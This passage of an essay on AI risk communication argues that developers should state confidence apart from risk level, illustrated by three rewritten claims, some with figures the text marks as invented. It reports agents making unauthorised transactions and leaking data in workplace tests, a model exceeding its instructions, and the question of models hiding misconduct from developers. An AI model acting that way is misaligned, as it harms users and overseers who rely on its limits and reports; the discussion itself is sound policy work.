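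A few words about the evidence can change how a verdict sounds. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 judgement that the risk from automated research was "very low" rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. That judgement could be worded as "very low, based mainly on a survey of 16 staff".

Developers should state their confidence separately from the risk level because two ratings of "low" can rest on very different evidence. The Pentagon's scale for evidence about non-lethal weapons addresses the same problem. The IPCC also reports confidence separately, but *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* notes that the panel generally gives a probability only when its confidence is high. That seems the wrong rule for AI catastrophes, because the developers with the weakest evidence would not have to give any estimate.

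Anthropic separated the level of risk from its confidence in that level when it assessed automated research in August 2026. It rated the risk "low" but was less confident than before, partly because its models had become too good for its most concrete tests to measure further progress, according to a news report on Webull. For misalignment, however, its doubts helped raise the risk level itself. Readers need to know how much of that increase came from doubt, because further research could remove that part.

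### Three claims rewritten

The first claim is for a consumer chatbot that its maker calls "safe for teens". The product and the figures are invented.

> In October 2026 we tested version 4.1 with 3,000 requests like those teenagers send about self-harm. No answer encouraged self-harm, but as many as 1 in 1,000 answers to such requests could. We did not test conversations longer than 50 messages.

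This wording replaces three words with 42, and it mentions self-harm to parents who may have come for help with homework. Many companies would refuse to print it on an app store page. But parents can act on it by being more careful about long conversations. It doesn't cover sexual content or medical advice, so the company would need a similar statement for each.

The second wording is for a workplace agent. OpenAI writes in its summary that "GPT-6 Astra more responsibly navigates browsing and workplace settings", but its published results would support a more specific claim.

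> In difficult workplace tests (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra made an unauthorised transaction in 4.3% of relevant cases and leaked data in 4.5%. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 7.4% and 8.8%. Both had instructions to ask before important actions. Rates in ordinary work will differ, so it is worth checking payments and outgoing files.

That wording takes 50 words instead of nine. It omits the uncertainty because OpenAI published these percentages without the number of tests behind them. It is also considerably less appealing. A buyer who reads "4.3%" may imagine one wrong payment in every 23, although OpenAI designed the tests to provoke mistakes. A competitor that publishes nothing will look better. But a manager would learn which of the agent's actions to check, and that the older model did worse.

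The third is for a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence. It expands on the "low" misalignment risk that Anthropic reported in August 2026, but the figure of one in 1,000 and the word "moderate" are invented.

> As of 15 July 2026, we judge that there is a low risk, less than 1 in 1,000 a year, that Mythos 5 or Model 2 helps cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions. This estimate excludes honest mistakes. Our main reason is that we think neither model could hide serious misconduct from us. Our confidence is moderate because we have not yet studied the records of a test in which Mythos 5 exceeded its instructions.

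This wording replaces one word, "low", with 75, which fits easily in a 186-page report but is too long for a headline. Journalists would probably quote only "1 in 1,000", and a company preparing to sell shares might prefer "low". The longer version is also easier to prove wrong. If somebody showed that Mythos 5 could hide serious misconduct, Anthropic would have to publicly withdraw its main reason. If it had said only "low", it could keep the word and find another reason for it.
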